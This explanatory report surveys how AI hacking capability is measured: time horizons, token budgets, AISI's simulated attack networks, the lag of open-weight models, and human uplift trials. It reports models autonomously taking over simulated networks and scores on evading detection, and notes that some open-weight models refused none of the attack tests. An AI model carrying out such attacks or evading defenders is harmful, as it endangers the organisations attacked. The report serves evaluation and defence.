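In a typical puzzle, the evaluator has already chosen the target, and a failed attempt sets off no alarm. A real intruder has to decide what to attack, keep track of dozens of steps and avoid being noticed.

Some evidence suggests that models that succeed at individual tasks can't always carry out a whole attack. In a separate test that Irregular ran on Beam, the model succeeded on 43% to 60% of individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the longer scenarios. AISI found a similar gap with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on separate tasks but got less far on a simulated company network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. AISI treats the network comparison as less certain because it has few networks to test on. It also can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because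 it couldn't sustain such a long piece of work.

A model can also do poorly on a single hacking task and still complete an attack on a network. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3, which never reached the final milestone on ExploitBench, completed an attack on the same simulated network in one of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended, and attacking it did not require the kind of browser exploit that ExploitBench tests. A low score on one hard skill is therefore poor evidence that a model can't carry out an attack, since the attack may not need that skill.

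## Time horizons and other ways of tracking capability over time

A success rate depends on the tasks in the test, so a rise from 40% to 60% on one test may mean more or less than the same rise on another. A saturated test can't show further improvement. Time horizons partly avoid these problems by expressing capability as the time a human expert would need for the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR developed the method for software engineering, and AISI and others have applied it to hacking.

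### How to calculate a time horizon

Evaluators start by estimating how long each task takes a human expert. They can time people doing it or, more cheaply, ask experts for an estimate. They then run the AI system on every task and record how often it succeeds. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so the next step is to fit a falling curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve, which has the form

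$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 0.8, which works out as $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $h$ is 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes when $\beta = 1$ and 30 minutes when $\beta = 2$. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart, treats the whole curve as a more complete summary than the 50% figure.

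To measure progress, evaluators take the models that were the most capable when they came out, plot their horizons against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

$$H(m) = H_0 \times 2^{m/d}$$

Here $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $m$ is the number of months since then and $d$ is the doubling time in months. The horizon grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ each year, which is $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$ for a doubling time of 8 months and about 5.9 for one of 4.7 months.

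A three-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours, and the system may need only minutes. It doesn't mean that the system can work unattended for three hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, points out. It also doesn't mean that the system can do every task that takes a person less than three hours. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

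### AISI's estimates

For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if given 2.5 million tokens per task. The estimate applies to tasks that resemble those in AISI's own suite.

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months for both 50% and 80% success rates. By February 2026 its estimate for 80% success had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

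Going from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost five doublings, or 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. About eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved all six of its tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the speed somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the leading models at hacking. But even a model with four times its horizon would have needed 14 months to reach eight hours at the February rate.

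AISI said in May 2026 that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Later models would run parallel to the old trend line, a few months ahead of it, if the break was isolated, but would move further from it with each release if the trend was faster. Two models from the same month aren't enough to tell which is happening. AISI's evidence from later in the year comes largely from simulated networks, including the Zero Energy results, which AISI describes as showing a rapid advance since April. These results don't give a new doubling time. In May, AISI had only two such networks, too few to use for time horizons.

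### Few long tasks and a ceiling

The long end of AISI's curve is based on very little data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks.

If AISI had overestimated these times by the same factor for every task, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be the same. If it had overestimated only the times for long tasks, progress would look faster than it was, because only recent models can do those tasks.

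Near-perfect scores also make the horizon hard to locate, because the success rate has to drop somewhere within the range of the tasks, and for Mythos Preview it barely does. AISI calculated its error bars by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs, and the upper ends are very high for the two newest models. An evaluator can't tell from the data whether a model would start to fail at 15 hours or still be succeeding at 50.

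Even the lower end is less certain than a perfect score suggests. If the six long tasks were a random sample of all tasks of that length, a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have about a one-in-20 chance of solving all six.

AISI also checked whether its trend depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model kept the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times a year. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend much on any one model, but the check doesn't test the human times or the choice of tasks, which affect all the models together.

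### The effect of the token cap

The cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps AISI's time horizons measurable but makes them too low. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

The cap probably affects the trend as well as the level. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher caps, so a fixed cap holds the newest models back the most. With a higher cap, the measured growth might well have been faster. The 4.7-month figure is best read as the growth in what models can do under a low cap.

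A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, indicates how much the token budget can affect a model's time horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed. That increase equals ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found for recent models.

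There are two reasons to treat the 10.5-hour estimate with caution. First, Lyptus re-ran only the failures, so the model got a second attempt as well as a bigger budget. Second, the longest tasks in the summary's list take an expert just under seven hours, so the estimate comes from extending the fitted curve past the data.

### How well independent estimates agree

The Lyptus study grew out of an earlier project. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed some weaknesses in that work, including its single-shot evaluations. Two grants that paid for a move into AI safety research led to the founding of Lyptus, an Australian non-profit,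 according to *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* (Peters).

The new study involved ten professional security experts and seven sets of tasks, ranging from seconds-long terminal commands to reproducing known flaws in real software. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% time horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

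Progress can't explain the whole jump from six minutes to three hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about eight months after the first measurements. At one doubling every five months, a six-minute horizon would have grown to about 18 minutes by then, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. Models improving faster than the trend may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and human times had also changed. Horizons from different studies are therefore not comparable, even when both studies concern hacking.

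The doubling times are closer together, at least for recent models:

| Estimate | Skill | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Cyber | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, from late 2024 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, from 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, from 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
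| METR's data, from late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI calculated the last figure from METR's results at 80% success, excluding Mythos Preview. Including it lowers the figure to 4 months. METR's tasks are broader than AISI's, so the similar pace suggests that hacking ability is improving along with general software skill.

The trend depends heavily on the starting date, as the two Lyptus figures show. A line fitted from 2019 includes years of slower progress, while using a line fitted from 2024 to forecast relies on the faster pace continuing. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of fitting the trend without models whose 50% horizon is above 16 hours. This keeps out unreliable estimates, but it also removes the models most likely to show whether progress has sped up.

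The studies used different tasks, so their agreement is some evidence that the recent pace is real. But they all measure difficulty by how long a task takes humans, so they would share any error this causes.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

AISI's time horizons couldn't show how big a jump Mythos Preview was, because the model had reached the limit of AISI's tasks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead combined the results of about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Such an index can still track progress after older benchmarks saturate, because newer and harder ones, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, still separate the strongest models.

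Most of the benchmarks test how well a model builds exploits. On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI calls Mythos Preview a clear leap in exploitation, but the interval is wide enough that its lead could be modest or more than a year.

Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found that some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, rather than from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. It also found that other tests were nearly saturated, which hid much of the difference between the models.

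The index partly overlaps with the other evidence, since it includes AISI's puzzles and simulated networks and some of Lyptus's results. It also mixes scoring rules, as some benchmarks give a model one attempt, while one counts a success if any of 16 attempts works. Epoch AI had to estimate what share of the tasks in some benchmarks is possible. It assumed 65% for ExploitGym and found that any assumption of 50% or more gave similar results.

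The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview reached these organisations. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an unchanged model.

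Some examples suggest that older models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found there. However, curl is a single, unusually well-checked project, so this result is weak evidence of how many flaws a new model would find in ordinary code.

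Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That could still matter a lot, since people have to check what the AI reports. But a time horizon wouldn't show this kind of progress, which is different from finding flaws that no earlier model could find.

Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend also depends on what one expects the trend to include. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models larger, but that this renewed ability was itself effectively a break. If he is right, future progress depends partly on whether developers can keep building larger models, which can't be predicted by extrapolating from past results.

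### How far open-weight models lag behind

Another way to track capability over time is to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. An evaluator tests a new open-weight model, finds the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

AISI published its first such analysis in July 2026. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February at all four difficulty levels of AISI's separate tasks. On a simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the separate tasks. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

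AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the separate tasks. The matching closed models stayed the same when it allowed 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The lag can shorten without the difference in ability shrinking if the leading horizon starts doubling faster. If the leading horizon doubles every 8 months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the leader's horizon is 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the follower's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that it is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On these figures, the lag of open-weight models shortened, but they got no closer to the leading models in ability.

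Other estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus put GLM-5, an earlier model, 5.7 months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that Epoch AI's index placed the later GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the index result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The lag may be shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Chinese model, 93 days behind the leading closed models in early December. But that estimate covers a different model and different tests, so it is weak evidence that open-weight developers find hacking harder to match than other skills.

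### The assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026 and updated in August, shows how much the lag depends on what counts as catching up. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. Kimi K3, released on 16 July, also completed it. By that standard, an open-weight developer caught up in about three months.

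Kimi K3 was much less reliable, however. It succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On average it reached step 17 of the attack's 32, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than the most recent leading models at both attacking the network and building exploits.

They also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines results from several tests. The scale is based on the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has a chance of about 91%. A lead of 120 points roughly doubles the odds. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

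*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article on national access to AI, describes the remaining gap as real but narrowing. It also points out that the evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison wasn't with the products most people can use. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the open-weight model may already be more useful, even if it is months behind on the test.

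### Why the lag matters to defenders

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of this works once anyone can download the weights. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

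In July, AISI cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made, but one had done so by the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, released K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and its weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same.

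The organisations that received Mythos Preview in April had somewhat longer, about seven months, before the weights of a comparable model became public. Most organisations had no such access and could use the time mainly for ordinary precautions such as faster patching.

The low cost of running these models makes the results at the end of this period more serious. A full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, but by AISI's estimate only $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't get as far. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the newer networks cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tests.

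Fixing a flaw may not protect users if attackers can build an exploit from the fix before users receive it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but that had not yet reached users.

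## Tests on simulated networks

Evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, to test how an AI system copes with an attack in which later steps depend on earlier ones. They give the system a distant goal, such as taking over the network. The system has to find out what is on the network, plan a route, keep track of what it has learned over hours of work, and try something else when a step fails. A single unsolved problem can end the whole attempt, whereas a system that fails a hacking puzzle loses one point and starts the next puzzle afresh.

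Being able to recover from mistakes can make a system much more likely to complete a long attack. As a rough calculation, suppose an attack has 32 steps and a system has an independent 95% chance of completing each one. If any failure ends the attempt, the system reaches the goal $0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$ of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it completes each step 99.75% of the time and reaches the goal $0.9975^{32} \approx 92\%$ of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a system that fails a step once is more likely to fail it again. Still, an improvement that adds a few points to a model's scores on short tasks can greatly increase how often it completes an attack on a range.

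At the start of 2026, many models were bad at recovering from errors. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models available by the end of January on Cybench's puzzles and found that the agents typically succeeded on the first try or not at all. After an error, they failed to debug their work or change strategy. They also consistently failed puzzles that needed long planning.

### Counting steps or completed attacks

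An evaluator can count the steps a system completes or record only whether it reached the goal. When few systems finish, counting steps is more informative because it separates those that stop early from those that nearly reach the goal. But a simple count gives every step the same weight, though the last few may matter most to the victim. Counting also requires a list of steps, which is easy to write if the evaluator planted a route to the goal and much harder otherwise.

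The average number of steps completed and the success rate can each mislead when reported alone. On AISI's range The Last Ones, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Three of its ten attempts reached the end, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, a little past halfway. A reader given only the average or only the 30% success rate could not work this out.

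### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has published these results on three of its ranges, in order of difficulty:

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
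| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The simulated attack in The Last Ones runs from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. When Mythos Preview first completed it in April 2026, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was averaging 16 steps and had never completed the attack.

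Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability precisely. A model with three successes in ten could plausibly have a true success rate from 11% to 60%, and one with six successes a rate from 31% to 83%. The later version of Mythos Preview was probably better than the first on this simulated network, especially since it also completed Cooling Tower, but luck may explain part of the difference.

The Cooling Tower range focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI drew no conclusion about whether the model could attack industrial equipment. On any long range, an attack can stall before the stage the evaluator most wants to know about, which is a good reason to keep testing single skills as well.

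Both of these small, undefended networks were easy targets, and the tests did not penalise models for actions that would have triggered security alerts in a real company. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. It also expected that, as models improved, ranges without defences would become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

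### Token budgets of up to 100 million

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, 40 times the cap it uses when measuring time horizons. According to AISI, no model it tested could complete the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under the lower cap, every model would have failed, and an evaluator might have concluded that none could carry out the attack.

A model can't fit 100 million tokens in its context window, so the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes. If the summary leaves out an important detail, the model may have to discover it again. A range therefore partly tests how well a model keeps notes, which hardly matters in a short puzzle.

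Even 100 million tokens may not be enough to find a model's limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether five models were still improving on The Last Ones when the budget ran out. They compared each model's average progress at the full budget with its progress at half of it:

$$g = \frac{y(100\text{ million}) - y(50\text{ million})}{\log_{10} 2}$$

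Here $y$ is the percentage of the 32 steps completed, and $g$ estimates how many percentage points a tenfold increase in budget would add at the same rate of progress. The researchers treated a value of $g$ below 1 as a sign that the model's progress had levelled off.

Three of the five models were still improving. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps, so both very weak and very strong models can have flat curves.

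However, doubling the budget only has to add about a tenth of a step on average to count as "still improving", and with five runs per model, chance could produce a gain that small. The 30-million minimum is stronger evidence that large budgets matter, because it concerns whether models could finish the attack at all.

Five attempts of 20 million tokens each would also use 100 million tokens, but on AISI's figures none of them would have completed The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that, outside hacking, splitting a budget between attempts helped least on tasks where the system's earlier actions have lasting effects on its environment, as they do on a network.

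Low token caps also make progress look slower. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For models released over about a year, AISI's time-horizon trend was around 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

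### Zero Energy

AISI built the Zero Energy range to stay difficult for some time. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The NCSC reviewed its security architecture. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate systems, management and research.

The Last Ones contained a deliberate route to takeover. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. They were given only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area.

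GPT-6 Astra made a twelfth attempt besides the 11 in the table, but an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut it short. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429.

News coverage concentrated on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took nearly three times as long. Some outlets compared the five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that those months were spent building the test. The time a team of human attackers would need to complete it would be a fairer comparison.

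Luck is an unlikely explanation for 12 successes out of 12, since a system with a true success rate of 78% would achieve this only about one time in 20. The result depended on a large token budget. With the 50-million-token limit that AISI uses for its hardest puzzles, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have ended before reaching the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore don't prove that it lacked the ability, and AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

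The low cost matters because an attacker can pay for many attempts. Irregular has proposed a measure for this, which AISI also uses on single tasks:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{total cost of all attempts}}{\text{number of successful attempts}}$$

For a system that always succeeds, the cost per success is the average cost of a run. A cheaper model that cost $30 a run and succeeded once in ten attempts would cost $300 per success. Its nine failures would also give an alert defender nine more chances to notice the attacker.

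Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model work this way on its earlier ranges. The agents that the Shanghai researchers tested in January rarely recovered from errors. The models and tasks were different, so the contrast doesn't measure progress, but the ability to recover is particularly useful on a range with no planted route.

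AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Both Astra models always succeeded, so the success rate can't distinguish them, but GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, which also covers GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What made Zero Energy easier

The network had stronger controls than The Last Ones, but a misconfigured router gave the models an unintended advantage. They were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network and take over outward-facing machines first. The router let them reach internal services without doing so. Although they still had no passwords or accounts, AISI describes their starting position as assumed compromise, meaning that they began as though they already had a foothold.

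The misconfiguration let the models skip the stage that would have tested breaking in, so the result is strong evidence of what they can do from inside a network but very weak evidence that they could have broken in. This is true even though real companies also misconfigure their networks. The error probably matters less when comparing the models with each other, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

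AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. From 10 to 13 November, it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. Ordinary customers therefore could not expect to repeat AISI's result, though approved security users with a more permissive version might come closer.

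No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack. A security team on a real network might have stopped a 15-hour attack long before it reached its goal.

Zorz also lists more specific reservations. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, since gaining control of an administrator account is not the same as stealing research or halting a business.

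The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now use cloud services to manage their accounts. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company. Thesis9 notes that the small size gave the models fewer possible ways in but also less to search. An attacker could also try to deceive a real company's staff, which was impossible here.

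Other conditions held the models back. The models had no internet access, unlike in the cyber test that led AISI to pause testing in August. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide might have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for these models on this network, but the same models could do much worse on a network with an active security team.

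In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test two starting points, one outside the network and one where the attacker already has a foothold, to separate breaking in from what comes afterwards. It also intends to test other developers' models on the range, which would allow the first direct comparison with OpenAI's.

### The missing defender

On an undefended range, a system can keep trying without being penalised for activity that defenders might detect. If defenders were watching the 32-step attack, and each step had an independent 5% chance of provoking an effective response, only 19% of attacks would get through all the steps. Retrying failed steps made success much more likely on an undefended range, but it would also give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

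A test by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency illustrates how much depends on the defenders. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the agency's human testers got into two organisations. The water facility quickly detected and isolated them, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Both organisations would have received the same result if the test had measured only whether the attackers got in. These are only two cases, and neither involved an AI attacker.

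Evading detection also seems to improve separately from other attack skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these average success rates on tests of individual skills:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra was better at attacking but practically no better at avoiding detection. Its perfect record on Zero Energy, where evading a security team brought no benefit, is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against one. Its chance of being caught can't be read directly from its 52% score on evasion either, because that chance depends on the defenders.

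Like Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Sol did better on separate tasks than on whole attacks. It scored 94% on Irregular's network tasks but never completed Zero Energy, although these results come from tests by different organisations.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The two may have meant different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had good preventive controls, but AISI had turned some protections off and given the models too much access. Neither result settles whether the model could get through every control that a careful organisation might use.

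AISI has planned since April to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges. Zero Energy added automated protection but not the rest of the plan. Once the ranges have defenders, results will also depend on how good those defenders are. A human team may respond differently each time, while an automated one is easier to repeat but may be easier to fool. To compare models fairly, AISI will need to keep the defence as constant as the network.

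### Open research ranges

Outsiders can't run AISI's ranges, but anyone can download the set-ups and testing software described in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai. The range has two parts. One tests whether a system can find and exploit flaws that are reachable from outside, using 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The other tests whether a system can spread from an entry point, using eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. A program checks each claimed success against what happened on the target.

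The researchers tested six AI systems with the same instructions and limits on the number of steps. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, came first in both parts:

| Part | With minimal information | With more detailed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Internal networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

In the web part, the hints can include where the vulnerable pages are and what type of flaw each one has. The hints roughly doubled the score, so much of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look. Even with the hints, the system missed two-thirds of the flaws, which means exploiting them was hard too.

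The web score corresponds to about 18 of the 110 flaws, or slightly more than one per application on average. An attacker may need only one serious flaw to get in, so the score does not mean that most of the applications were safe. The systems also found real vulnerabilities that were not on the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown one in a popular AI image-generation program. A score based only on the listed flaws leaves out these discoveries, which could be just as useful to an attacker.

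Some of the internal networks have defences, such as antivirus software, decoy machines called honeypots, and monitoring that reacts to suspicious behaviour. The systems sometimes adapted their attacks to get past a machine's protection, but they also set off decoys, left warning signs, failed to complete long chains of steps and gave different results between runs. Liu and colleagues at Fudan concluded that the systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

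That conclusion applies to GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries. The Zero Energy results supersede it for undefended networks, but not for networks with decoys and monitoring, which Zero Energy did not include. Running the Astra models on AgentCyberRange would help show whether they can also avoid being noticed. GPT-5.5's 31.7% is not comparable with its three completions in ten of The Last Ones, because the first is a share of tasks across eight networks and the second is the share of attempts that completed the attack on a single network.

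PACEbench, which Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory use to test autonomous attacks, is more varied. In February 2026 they added 17 environments, bringing the total to 32 in four scenarios, some with defences. They aim to cover an attack from reconnaissance to its final action and to test whether the AI adapts to complex surroundings and countermeasures. With 32 environments, one network's peculiarities affect the overall result less than in a test with a single range.

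Open ranges let other researchers check the scoring and repeat a test with a new model, but they have the same contamination risk as public puzzles. An evaluator could check methods on open ranges and keep some unpublished networks for the final measurement.

Commercial measures also need scrutiny for conflicts of interest. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which has a Cyber Weapon Index, sells cyber security services, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the threat from AI appears.

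## Tests with human participants

Tests need human participants to show whether AI makes people better attackers, or whether people fall for the messages it writes. Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Deception experiments compare how often people respond to messages written by AI and by humans. In contests, AI systems and professionals attack the same target, which shows how close an AI system comes to replacing an expert.

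### Trials of uplift

Researchers have published few controlled trials of uplift in cyber attack. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial at Meta with 62 employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half were novices with technical jobs. They spent an hour on a Hack The Box challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge with Llama 3 405B, Meta's open-weight model. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

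All participants had the AI in the second hour, so practice in the first may have made it look more useful than it was. Wan and colleagues also mention that the second hour sometimes ran into participants' meetings, which would have the opposite effect. The two challenges may also have differed in difficulty. *Helpful or Harmful? (2026)*, a trial of people repairing vulnerabilities, addresses differences in difficulty by having each person do two tasks with AI and two without, so that each task is done with AI by some people and without it by others.

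A larger trial avoided both problems by randomly assigning each person to a group with AI or a group without it. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, an American research institute, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with chatbots based on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among more technical participants. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

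An uplift of 18 points would matter a great deal, but the trial was too small to show whether it was real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 38%, for example, researchers would need about 100 novices in each group. RAND had 157 participants in total, across all skill levels. The harder attacks provide even less information because almost everyone failed them, which left little room for a difference between groups.

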